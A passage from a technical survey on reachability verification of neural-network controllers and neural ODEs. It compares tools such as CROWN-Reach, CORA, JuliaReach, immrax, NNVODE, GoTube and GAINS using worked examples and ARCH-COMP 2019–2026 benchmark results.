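The box in step 1 only determines where the linear bounds are valid. The control still depends on the initial state through the Taylor model, so much of the uncertainty can cancel in step 4.

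If CROWN uses parallel lines in the one-ReLU example, the control is

u = −0.5x − 0.25, plus or minus 0.25

With x = α, the next state is 0.75α − 0.125 ± 0.125, which lies between −1 and 0.75. JuliaReach's zonotope contains the same linear function and error, but its result is one unit wider because the control has its own variable.

A further difficulty is that a Taylor model contains only one polynomial for each variable, so it cannot keep two lines with different slopes. If the upper bound is u ≤ −x and the lower bound is u ≥ −0.5x − 0.5, the two lines together place the next state between −1 and 0.5, which is exact. If the tool instead takes the line halfway between the bounds and adds a constant error, the range is again −1 to 0.75. A tighter pair of lines may therefore give no better Taylor model. The developers say that they extended CROWN and its slope-adjusting version, α-CROWN,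 to work with flowpipes.

The results for the example are:

| Handover | Next state | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −1 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Polynomial zonotope, as in CORA | −1 to 0.625 | 1.625 |
| Parallel linear bounds in a Taylor model, as in CROWN-Reach | −1 to 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Exact range of u on its own, as in NNV | −1.5 to 1 | 2.5 |
| Zonotope with new variables, as in JuliaReach | −1.5 to 1.25 | 2.75 |

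This example has only one neuron and one period, so it isolates the handover between controller and plant but cannot rank the tools. JuliaReach keeps relations between state variables, which a system with a single state does not have, and its precision on the plant can matter more than the precision it loses at the controller.

#### Parallel splitting

Linear bounds are quick to compute but loose on large sets, so CROWN-Reach also splits the initial set. For smooth activation functions, halving a small input range reduces the gap between the upper and lower bounding lines to about a quarter.

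The parts do not depend on each other, so CROWN-Reach can analyse many of them at once, computing the network bounds for many boxes on a graphics card and the Taylor models on several processor threads. A large network therefore need not slow the analysis much. A plant with many state variables is harder to analyse, because Flow* has to process polynomials in all of those variables for every box.

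CORA instead spends more time on each enclosure so that it needs fewer parts. Which approach is faster depends on the number of state variables and how much parallel hardware the user has.

### immrax: one trajectory for the whole set

immrax looks for a larger differential equation whose variables are the bounds of the reachable set. A single trajectory of this embedding system then encloses all trajectories of the original system. In the 2025 and 2026 competitions, the developers used two versions, one for boxes and one for polytopes.

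#### The interval version

For n state variables, the interval version has 2n variables, a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. To keep trajectories inside, the upper bound of x₁ has to rise at least as fast as x₁ can rise at any point on the face where x₁ equals that bound. Speeds elsewhere in the box do not matter. The rules for the other bounds follow in the same way.

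*immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) states the resulting guarantee that a state starting within the initial bounds stays within the moving bounds at all later times. This holds even if a disturbance varies during the run, provided that the disturbance stays within its own limits.

The method still suffers from wrapping. In the rotating square from the section on differential equations, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁. On the right-hand face, x₂ can be as large as its upper bound, so that face moves outwards at a speed equal to the bound, and the other faces move outwards in the same way. After one time unit the box is e ≈ 2.72 times its original width. The earlier step-by-step calculation approaches the same factor as the steps get shorter.

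Jafarpour and colleagues describe two ways to include the network. The interconnection-based method first bounds the control and then inserts this range into the plant's equation. The interaction-based method combines linear bounds on the network with the plant's derivatives before it inserts any intervals. Suppose that

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u, with u = −x₁ − x₂

The two x₂ terms cancel, so dx₁/dt = −x₁. On the face where x₁ = 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the interconnection-based method bounds u between −2 and 0. It then adds the range of x₂, which gives an upper bound of 1 on dx₁/dt and so allows x₁ to rise. The interaction-based method adds the coefficients first, so the x₂ terms cancel and it gives the correct value, dx₁/dt = −1.

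The tool immrax needs bounds on the plant in the form of coefficients, which can cancel against those of the controller. For a function by itself, these bounds can be looser than those from direct interval arithmetic. For example, for (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1, direct interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 0.04, while the derivative-based coefficients give −0.08 to 0.08.

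The computations are simple enough to handle large systems and to run on graphics cards. Jafarpour and colleagues tested their earlier tool, ReachMM, on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. With immrax, Harapanahalli and colleagues analysed a car model from 1,296 initial boxes in 0.2 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 11 seconds on the processor, although the processor was faster for a single box. These times exclude compilation, which can take much longer than the analysis. In a separate pendulum problem, set-up and compilation took 148 seconds, while the optimisation took under 3 seconds.

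immrax can also calculate how the bounds change when a parameter of the controller changes. This makes it possible to train or adjust a controller for a small reachable set, instead of only checking it afterwards.

#### The polytope version

A polytope can rotate and stretch with the flow, so it avoids much of the wrapping. The version for polytopes builds on the theory that Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, developed. It describes the set by inequalities of the form

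aₖ · (x − c) ≤ yₖ

The embedding system moves all three quantities:

- The centre c follows an ordinary trajectory of the system.
- Each vector aₖ, which sets the direction of a face, follows da/dt = −Aᵀa, where A is the matrix of first derivatives at the centre. For a linear system this turns the face exactly with the flow.
- Each offset yₖ increases fast enough to cover whatever the rotation does not account for. In a linear system without disturbances, nothing remains and the offsets stay constant.

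For the rotating square, the faces turn with the trajectories, and the polytope is exactly the rotated square at every moment. For a nonlinear system, the offsets must cover the linearisation error, which CORA also bounds when it linearises an equation.

The theorem allows the faces to turn in almost any way, as long as the offsets compensate and the faces meet certain regularity conditions. A poor choice of A therefore makes the set larger, but the method remains sound.

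The developers bound the network using CROWN with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds, so the network's output is described by one linear function plus an error of constant width. The linear function can become part of A, so that the faces rotate with the closed-loop dynamics, and the offsets account for the error.

The polytope version needs more variables than the interval version. With twelve state variables and 24 faces, it needs 324 (12 for the centre, 288 for the directions of the faces and 24 for the offsets), compared with 24 for the interval version.

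#### Why the controller has to be continuous

Both versions need a rate of change that depends only on the current state and any disturbances. With continuous feedback, the closed loop dx/dt = f(x, N(x)) has this form. Under sample-and-hold, the control u depends on the last sampled state, which cannot be determined from the current state. CORA solves this by adding u to the state variables, but representing the set as a box would immediately lose the relation between x and u.

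Replacing sample-and-hold with continuous feedback changes the true reachable set as well as the computed one. In the one-ReLU example, the control weakens as x falls under continuous feedback, so the true range of x after 0.5 time units is −1 to 0.607 instead of −1 to 0.5.

#### Numerical errors

The guarantee applies to the exact trajectory of the embedding system. In the 2024 paper, immrax approximates this trajectory with Euler's method or Tsit5, a more accurate Runge-Kutta method. Neither method bounds the error it introduces. Harapanahalli and colleagues also note that the tool did not then bound rounding errors.

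Integration error can matter when the steps are large. For dx/dt = x with a starting range of −1 to 1, the exact upper bound after one time unit is 2.718. Euler's method with steps of 0.1 gives 2.594, so the computed range misses some states that the system reaches. Tsit5 or shorter steps make the error much smaller, but a strict proof requires a bound on it. Flow* and JuliaReach's TMJets include the integration error in the remainder. An immrax user can at least repeat the run with shorter steps and check that the result holds with a margin well above the change between runs.

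## Verifying neural ODEs

A neural ODE, dz/dt = g(z), already has the form that ODE tools accept, and the same theory applies when g is a network. The practical difficulty is that a tool has to enclose the network in every integration step, often more than once, because the network is the derivative. For one 10-second model, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave Flow* a step of 0.002 seconds, which makes 5,000 steps. In an NNCS with a control period of 0.1 seconds, a tool has to bound the network only 100 times in a 10-second run.

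Flow* requires a separate equation for each state variable, which can add computation. In a network with two state variables and five tanh neurons, the same five tanh terms appear in both equations, and a tool that does not detect the repetition evaluates them twice.

In the worst case, some of the computing time needed for verification is unavoidable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a trajectory of a piecewise linear neural ODE, computed in discrete steps, enters a target region within T steps. Even with only five state variables, this problem is NP-complete when computing time may grow polynomially with T, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Without a limit on T, the problem is undecidable. The proof does not cover smooth activations such as tanh, and the worst-case result cannot be used to predict how long a particular model will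 take to verify.

### A process or a layer

When a neural ODE models a process, the tool has to check the flowpipe over the whole horizon, but there are usually few state variables. When a neural ODE replaces a stack of layers, the tool still has to enclose the whole trajectory, but it only has to check the property on the final set. However, the state is then the previous layer's output, which can be thousands of numbers in an image classifier.

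Designers sometimes add state variables to make a neural ODE more expressive. With a single variable, no neural ODE can turn x into −x for all x, because the trajectories from −1 and 1 would have to cross, and solutions of an ODE never do. With an extra variable, the trajectories can go around each other. This augmentation helps the model learn, but each added variable increases the computation needed for verification.

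### NNVODE: one layer at a time

NNVODE handles a GNODE by passing a set through the chain:

1. Start with the set of inputs.
2. If the next layer is an ordinary network layer, compute its output set with star sets.
3. If it is a neural ODE, look up its integration time and compute the reachable set, either at the final time or over the whole interval.
4. Use the result as the input set of the following layer, converting it to another form if necessary.

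For fully connected ReLU layers, the user can choose between the exact and the approximate star method. Convolutional and pooling layers use ImageStars, which are star sets for images.

The method for a neural ODE depends on whether its network is linear. If no layer has a nonlinear activation function, the layers collapse into one matrix. With two layers,

dz/dt = W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = Az + c, where A = W₂W₁ and c = W₂b₁ + b₂

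This is an ordinary linear system, and NNVODE propagates star sets through it. A large number of state variables can make the dynamics seem more complex than they are. The largest image classifier in the paper has a neural ODE with 2,704 state variables but an intermediate layer of only 10 neurons, so the derivative is always a combination of at most 11 fixed directions, ten from W₂ and one from b₂.

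For a nonlinear neural ODE, NNVODE calls CORA and uses its zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes. A zonotope converts to a star set exactly, but converting a star set with arbitrary constraints to a zonotope usually enlarges the set. A chain with several nonlinear neural ODEs can therefore lose precision each time a star set is converted to a zonotope.

### GoTube and the meaning of its confidence level

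GoTube grew out of stochastic Lagrangian reachability, which *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) introduced. Both methods start from a ball of initial states and compute a new ball, or in some versions an ellipsoid, for each of a series of times. At each time, they estimate how far any trajectory can be from the one that started at the centre.

The tool simulates trajectories from random points on the surface of the initial ball. Sampling the surface is enough because an ODE maps the boundary of the initial set to the boundary of the reachable set. The tool must also account for the points it did not sample. Suppose it proposes a ball of radius 3, and the largest sampled distance from the centre is 2. If one sampled trajectory ends at a distance of 1.8, and the distance between nearby trajectories grows by at most a factor of 4, then every trajectory that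 starts within (3 − 1.8)/4 = 0.3 of that sample also ends inside the proposed ball. These neighbourhoods are called caps, and the tool keeps sampling until they cover enough of the surface.

GoTube's result holds only with a chosen confidence, because the tool bounds the separation factor statistically, from the samples themselves. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which applies GoTube to learned controllers, describes this bound. The caps would give a proof if the factor were certain and they covered the whole surface. In the 2022 experiments, the permitted failure probability γ was 0.01, so the confidence was 99%.

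The 99% refers to the chance that the tool's random sampling produces a ball containing every trajectory, not to the share of trajectories that stay inside the ball. If a run fails, the ball misses some trajectories and the tool gives no warning.

The confidence level also applies only to the ball at a single computed time. A 10-second run with a step of 0.01 has 1,000 balls, and 99% confidence in each does not guarantee 99% confidence in all of them together. The simplest way to guarantee 99% overall would be to lower γ from 0.01 to 0.00001. This would take about 2.5 times as many iterations, according to the 2020 paper's bound, which grows with −ln γ. Even then, the balls would not cover the moments between the computed times or account for errors in the numerical solver that simulates the trajectories.

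The number of state variables, n, is a more serious obstacle. The same bound contains the factor (δ₀/r)²ⁿ, where δ₀ is the radius of the initial ball and r is the smallest cap radius. Halving r multiplies the factor by 16 for two variables and by about a million for ten. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, therefore consider the approach intractable for high-dimensional models, although the 2020 paper claims that it scales to large, real-life neural ODEs.

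### The experiments of 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with three other tools. The table shows five of their twelve runs, with times in seconds and a limit of two hours:

| Model | Horizon | Input uncertainty | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 0.1 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | 0.1 | timeout | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
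| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 0.01 | timeout | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 s | 0.0001 | timeout | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cartpole | 2 s | 0.0001 | timeout | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

On the 2-second cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, JuliaReach was about 24 times as fast as NNVODE and 86 times as fast as GoTube. *Iterated Narrow Networks* attributes the decline of verifiers over long integration times to the problem rather than the tools, but these speed differences show that the method matters a great deal too. The initial uncertainty was tiny, so even the successful runs covered very little of the cartpole's state space.

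In the paper's results, NNVODE took about a quarter as long as JuliaReach on the 10-second attractor, and Flow* was faster than JuliaReach on the linear spiral, although the paper calls JuliaReach the fastest tool in every case. JuliaReach computed the tightest sets on every model except the linear spiral. GoTube's sets were the largest in most cases, possibly in part because its tightness setting of 1.5 allows a radius 50% larger than the largest sampled distance.

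The team notes that they tried only a few settings for each tool, which matters most for Flow*. On the nonlinear spiral, they let the order of its Taylor models range from 6 to 20. With two state variables and time, a polynomial of order 20 can have 1,771 terms. JuliaReach ran with order 5 in time and order 1 in the initial state, which allows at most 18 terms. The timeouts may therefore be due as much to the settings as to Flow* itself.

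A later paper, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), suggests that Flow* can handle some nonlinear neural ODEs. It builds neural abstractions (networks trained to imitate a model) with sigmoid activations, writes them symbolically as nonlinear ODEs and verifies them with Flow*.

#### The price of extra state variables

The damped oscillator isolates the effect of augmentation. The base model has two state variables inside the neural ODE, and the team added one or two more. NNVODE offers four CORA methods for such models. The times are again in seconds:

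| Added variables | Zonotope, fixed settings | Zonotope, adaptive | Polynomial zonotope, fixed settings | Polynomial zonotope, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 575 | 202 | 654 |
| 1 | 146 | 4,205 | 1,574 | 3,441 |
| 2 | 441 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Two added variables multiplied the time of the fastest method by 13. The slower methods gained little, because all four sets were almost the same size where the team could compare them. (The paper's appendix lists the oscillator's layers without activation functions, which would make the model linear, although the text treats it as nonlinear.)

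In a test with random GNODEs, each containing two nonlinear neural ODEs, extra state variables also added more computation time than extra inputs or outputs. But larger models did not always take longer. At the largest input uncertainty, a model with five state variables in each neural ODE took 1,226 seconds, while one with the same neural ODE sizes and one more input took 244 seconds.

#### A cruise-control plant learned from data

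In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a network controls a car that follows another, and the distance between them must stay above a safe minimum. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept the controller and replaced the plant with neural ODEs trained on simulation data. They kept the equations for position and speed, and the neural ODEs learned only how the accelerations change.

NNVODE proved the property for all three plants. It took 14.9 seconds with the original plant, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one. Although the nonlinear network has only 14 neurons, its analysis took 67 times as long as that of the original equations.

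The linear version was fast but had the largest reachable set. A modeller with usable physical equations gains nothing in verification by replacing them with a nonlinear network. If the model can only be built from data, a linear neural ODE is worth trying first. In either case, the proof covers only the learned plant, not the real car.

#### Image classifiers

The six classifiers recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The team took 50 random images and asked whether the predicted digit stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 0.5, 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. (The text gives the smallest change as 0.05, the results table as 0.5.) Results for five of the models are:

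| Layers before the neural ODE | State variables | Images proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 98 to 100% | 0.08 to 0.12 s |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 96 to 100% | 0.11 to 0.50 s |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 86 to 98% | 14 to 18 s |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 100% | 177 to 294 s |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 100% | 1,064 to 1,736 s |

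The neural ODEs in these classifiers could have far more state variables than those in the earlier experiments because they are all linear. With nonlinear neural ODEs, three of NNVODE's four methods failed at four state variables, so the results don't show that NNVODE can verify a classifier whose neural ODE is nonlinear. The changes to the images were also small, at most 0.8% of the pixel range. A second test allowed changes of up to 10%, but only in 80 of the 784 pixels, and the proportion of images for which the small convolutional model was proved robust fell to 78%.

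### Deterministic tools since 2022

NNVODE is no longer the only tool for the general class. Its developers merged it into NNV 2.0, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) still lists neural ODEs among the supported models, though the new version's main additions are in other areas, such as video, graph networks and uncertain weights. NNV3 also has a sampling-based mode with probabilistic guarantees, so users need to check which mode produced a result.

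Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) present TNODEV, a newer alternative, as a verifier for standalone neural ODEs, GNODEs, and neural ODEs controlled by a neural network. They also describe ModelVerification.jl, a Julia toolbox, as a deterministic tool that lists neural ODEs among its architectures, though this does not establish that it accepts every GNODE.

According to Sayed and colleagues, NNV 2.0 makes a single reachability call for each question and leaves any splitting of the input set to the user. TNODEV automates the splitting:

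1. Simulate trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the input set. If one violates the property, return it as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, enclose the final states in a box and compare the box with the safe set.
3. If the box does not fit, split the input set and repeat step 2 for each part.
4. Stop when every part is safe, or return "unknown" when the limit on time or splits is reached.

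Repeated calls are practical only if each one takes little computation, so TNODEV uses intervals. Like immrax, it replaces the n state variables with 2n moving bounds and computes a single trajectory of the larger system. It first uses CORA to compute a rough enclosure of the whole trajectory, then bounds the network's derivatives over that enclosure to determine how fast each bound must move.

Suppose the derivative of f₁ with respect to x₂ lies between −0.2 and 1. If it were never negative, the lowest speed of x₁ would always occur at the lower bound of x₂. TNODEV adds 0.2x₂ to f₁ to make the derivative nonnegative, then subtracts the same term evaluated at the opposite bound of x₂. The lower bound of x₁ then moves at the speed f₁ has at the lower bounds, minus 0.2 times the width of x₂'s range. This is safe but conservative, and it becomes more conservative as the box widens, so splitting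 the box gives tighter bounds.

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, where CORA and NNV 2.0 compute tighter sets but the interval method is faster. Boxes fit models such as the spirals particularly poorly because of the wrapping effect.

Another limitation of TNODEV is that it checks the state only at the final time. This suits a neural ODE used as a layer but cannot show that a process stays safe throughout. TNODEV also computes the moving bounds with a numerical solver, so unless the solver's error is bounded separately, its results need the same caution as those from immrax.

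#### Reusing other verifiers

Two other approaches avoid the nonlinear flowpipe. The first uses a residual network, or ResNet, in which one block computes z + g(z), where g is a network. Euler's method with a step of 1 gives the same formula for the neural ODE dz/dt = g(z). In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) bound the difference between the two models. If a network verifier proves that the ResNet's outputs stay inside the safe set by more than this bound, the neural ODE is also safe. The approach is useful only if the bound is small. For dz/dt = −z, the ResNet outputs 0 for every input z, while the neural ODE outputs about 0.37z.

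The other approach is for neural ODEs with ReLU activations. Abate and colleagues translate their abstractions into hybrid systems, and the same translation applies directly to these ODEs. The resulting hybrid system has one mode for each region of the state space where no neuron switches on or off. With one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, there are at most 56 regions for two state variables and 386 for four.

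### Training a neural ODE for verification

A neural ODE is easier to verify if its trajectories do not separate much. If C is a Lipschitz constant of the map from input to output, a ball of radius r around an input ends up inside a ball of radius Cr, so a verifier can bound the output without computing a flowpipe. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) adds a training term that encourages trajectories to converge, which corresponds to a C below 1. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) instead makes small changes to the weights of a trained model. It aims for a moderate C above 1, because a model that contracts everything loses accuracy.

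A robustness guarantee needs a valid upper bound on C for the trained model. Encouraging a small C during training does not prove such a bound, and better results against attacks are only evidence of robustness.

### The equation and the program that runs it

Most of these tools analyse the exact solution of the neural ODE, but a computer runs a numerical solver, so a property proved for the exact solution may not hold for the solver's output. For dz/dt = −3z, the exact solution shrinks to about 5% of its starting value in one time unit. Euler's method with a step of 1 turns z into −2z, so the program's output doubles in size at every step.

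*ResNet After All* found that if a neural ODE was trained using a solver with steps that were too coarse, switching to a more accurate solver made the model's accuracy drop sharply, because the network had learned to work with the solver's errors. A reachability tool that analyses such a model's equation is therefore analysing a different function from the one the designer tested.

If the solver takes fixed steps, the user can unroll it into a feed-forward network and give that to a network verifier. Adaptive solvers are harder to verify because they choose each step size from an error estimate that depends on the input. A set of inputs can therefore lead to infinitely many sequences of steps.

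Zeqiri and colleagues address this with GAINS, which changes both the solver and the analysis. The solver can only keep its step size, or multiply or divide it by a fixed factor such as 2. This leaves few possible next states. From time 0 with a step of 1/2, it can accept the step and move to time 1/2, or reject it and try again with 1/4. GAINS records every combination of time and step size in a graph. It merges routes that reach the same combination, so the work grows roughly with the square of the integration time instead of exponentially. It then carries interval and linear bounds through the graph, much as CROWN does through the layers of a network.

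The team tested GAINS on classifiers in GNODE form, with two convolutional layers and one neural ODE. The figures below are for MNIST and give the permitted change to each pixel as a fraction of the pixel range. "Certified" means the prediction is correct and GAINS proved that no permitted change alters it.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified, 0.10 | Certified, 0.15 | Certified, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
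| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAINS, for changes up to 0.11 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, for changes up to 0.22 | 91.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% | 79.7% |

The changes are more than ten times as large as those NNVODE allowed over a whole image. However, GAINS certified no images for models trained without it, including the model trained on attacked images, which resisted the team's attacks on 95.4% of images at 0.10. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, GAINS certified 62.5% of images at 0.10 after training for changes up to 0.11, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 75.1%.

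GAINS training reduced accuracy much less for forecasts of medical measurements. When the last 24 hours of data were missing, training raised the average error only from 0.512 to 0.515. For 96.2% of the patients' records, GAINS proved that input changes of up to 0.05 could increase the error by no more than 10% plus 0.01.

The team also attacked the solver's choice of steps directly. On MNIST, changes of up to 0.10 altered the sequence of steps for 98.9% of images after standard training and for 65 to 73% after GAINS training. A different sequence does not necessarily change the prediction, but an analysis that assumes one fixed sequence would miss most of these cases. A GAINS certificate covers the modified solver, so the deployed program must use that solver with the same settings.

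## What the tools prove on shared benchmarks

Most comparisons so far come from papers where a team ran other teams' tools alongside its own. In ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, each tool's developers choose its settings. One category covers neural-network control systems. The organisers do not rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues write that the competition aims to show the range of existing solutions, and that agreeing on benchmarks required compromises that may favour some tools.

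Since 2023, developers have submitted their tools as Docker images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run), which all run on the same hardware. The 2026 server has a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. In 2021 and 2022, developers ran the tools on their own machines, so running times from those years are harder to compare.

### Entrants from 2019 to 2026

| Year | Benchmarks | Tools |
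|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig |
| 2020 | 7 | NNV, ReachNN, VenMAS and at least one other |
| 2021 | 7 | JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig |
| 2022 | 10 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR |
| 2023 | 10 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2024 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2025 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2026 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach |

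Sherlock's only confirmed entry was in the first edition, which *ARCH COMP19 Category Report* describes. Verisig competed in 2019 and again in 2021. According to *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021), the 2021 version already used preconditioning and shrink wrapping, the two techniques that distinguish Verisig 2.0. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) records POLAR's only entry, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) records GoTube's.

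The 2020 row is partly deduced. Sasaki and colleagues name ReachNN and VenMAS, a verifier for neural agents, among the past participants, and these two tools could have competed only in 2020. Johnson and colleagues count seven different tools over the first three years. Four of them competed in 2019 or 2021, so the other three must have competed in 2020.

NNV, the one tool that left the competition between 2025 and 2026, had taken part in every earlier edition. Sasaki and colleagues give no reason for its absence. Taylor Johnson, one of NNV's developers, is still a co-author of their report, so the team has not left the competition altogether.

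In its last entry, NNV decided 15 of the 23 instances (combinations of controller, initial set and property). Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the remaining unknowns to the method's loose enclosures. Outside the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, NNV was the slowest tool on every instance it decided except the cart with a rotating weight under its ReLU controller. It verified that instance in 25 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 232 at the time.

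### The 2026 results

The table covers all the benchmarks except VerticalCAS, for which the teams used custom methods and simplified models. A number alone is the proof time in seconds, and a dash means the tool has no reported result. TORA is the competition's name for the cart with a rotating weight. The immrax results are for continuous feedback, which makes the closed loop different.

| Benchmark (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
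|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, stay inside, ReLU (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, reach, "sigmoid" (4) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| TORA, reach, "tanh" (4) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle car (4) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, less robust (4) | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
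| Double pendulum, more robust (4) | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane (12) | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | contradictory |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard (4) | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust (4) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
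| CartPole (4) | 227, smaller set | unknown | – | – |

"Contradictory" means that the competition report gives two different verdicts for immrax, one in its table and the other in its text.

Of these 15 instances, CROWN-Reach decided 13, CORA 12 (not counting CartPole, where it used a smaller initial set) and JuliaReach 11. No tool was consistently the fastest. Among the three tools that analyse sample-and-hold, JuliaReach was fastest on six instances, CROWN-Reach on five and CORA on two.

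#### The quadrotor and the double pendulum

On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA. The goal is an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06, and the analysis covers 50 control periods. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 subsets and had to carry Taylor models in twelve state variables through each one. Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting for CORA.

The original results list JuliaReach as "unknown" with a time of 9.5 seconds, which could mislead readers. According to the text, that is how long JuliaReach took to prove the property for the much smaller initial set of ±0.004, not how long it ran on the full set before stopping without a proof.

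The tools' ranking is reversed on the double pendulum with the less robust controller. Both angles and both angular velocities must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second, or 20 control periods. CORA could neither prove nor disprove this property, whereas CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825. The double pendulum has a third as many state variables as the quadrotor, but its equations contain quotients and products of trigonometric functions. JuliaReach used an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹ here, compared with 0.1 for the quadrotor.

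CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. On the navigation benchmark, it kept splitting the initial set and found a proof after 412 seconds. A longer run with splitting might also help here, but the published results are not enough to tell.

#### Violations are quick to find

All three tools found the same two violations, and each tool took less than seven seconds. For the airplane, JuliaReach started with every uncertain variable at its highest value, and the plane left the permitted range within seven control periods. With the same choice of starting point, the more robust double-pendulum controller failed within 18 periods.

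The airplane has as many state variables as the quadrotor, but one trajectory was enough to show that the airplane violates its specification. It therefore makes sense to test a new controller from the corners of the initial set first, although violations can also start elsewhere.

#### Why nobody proved the docking property

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance:

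speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The plant is linear and has four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to the property, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's computed set grows uncontrollably, which is a problem with the enclosure and would occur with any property. JuliaReach proved the nonlinear property after its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

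Another reason may be that the spacecraft can start very close to the speed limit. Each of the two velocity components starts between −0.28 and 0.28, so the initial speed can be as high as 0.396. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106. At the closest point, the distance is about 99 and the speed limit is 0.403. The worst initial state is therefore within 2% of the limit, and even a slightly enlarged set will cross it. With half the velocity range, the highest initial speed is 0.198, less than half the limit.

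Three tools verified a docking controller in the POLAR-Express comparison of 2023, but that controller was a smaller network with additional inputs.

### What splitting costs

The developers often leave some variables unsplit because each split multiplies the number of boxes. The next table shows their choices, with NNV's figures from 2025 and the rest from 2026. A variable counts as uncertain if its initial value is a range.

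| Benchmark | Uncertain variables | Tool | Division | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | JuliaReach | 3 × 4 | 12 | 4.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | NNV | 35 × 40 | 1,400 | 99 s |
| Unicycle car | 4 | JuliaReach | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 | 7.1 s |
| TORA, stay inside | 4 | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 | 2.9 s |
| TORA, stay inside | 4 | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 | 66 s |
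| TORA, reach, "tanh" | 4 | NNV | 4 × 8 × 6 × 4 | 768 | 64 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 3,466 s |

The NNV rows illustrate how losing the link between state and control increases the number of boxes a tool needs. For the single pendulum, NNV needed more than 100 times as many boxes as JuliaReach. On TORA's reach problem, it needed 768 boxes for a controller that JuliaReach verified without splitting.

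On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many boxes as JuliaReach but finished in less than a tenth of the time. CROWN-Reach analyses boxes in parallel, and each box takes less computation because it starts from a smaller set. JuliaReach analysed the 240 boxes for TORA one after another, although they are independent and could be analysed in parallel.

Each box also takes longer to analyse when the system has more state variables. CROWN-Reach averages about 0.3 seconds per box for the double pendulum and 3.4 seconds for the quadrotor. Part of that difference comes from analysing the quadrotor over 50 control periods and the double pendulum over only 20.

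CROWN-Reach did not split two of the quadrotor's six uncertain variables, and it split another only in half. Dividing each of the six into eight parts would give 262,144 boxes. At the same rate, the analysis would take about ten days.

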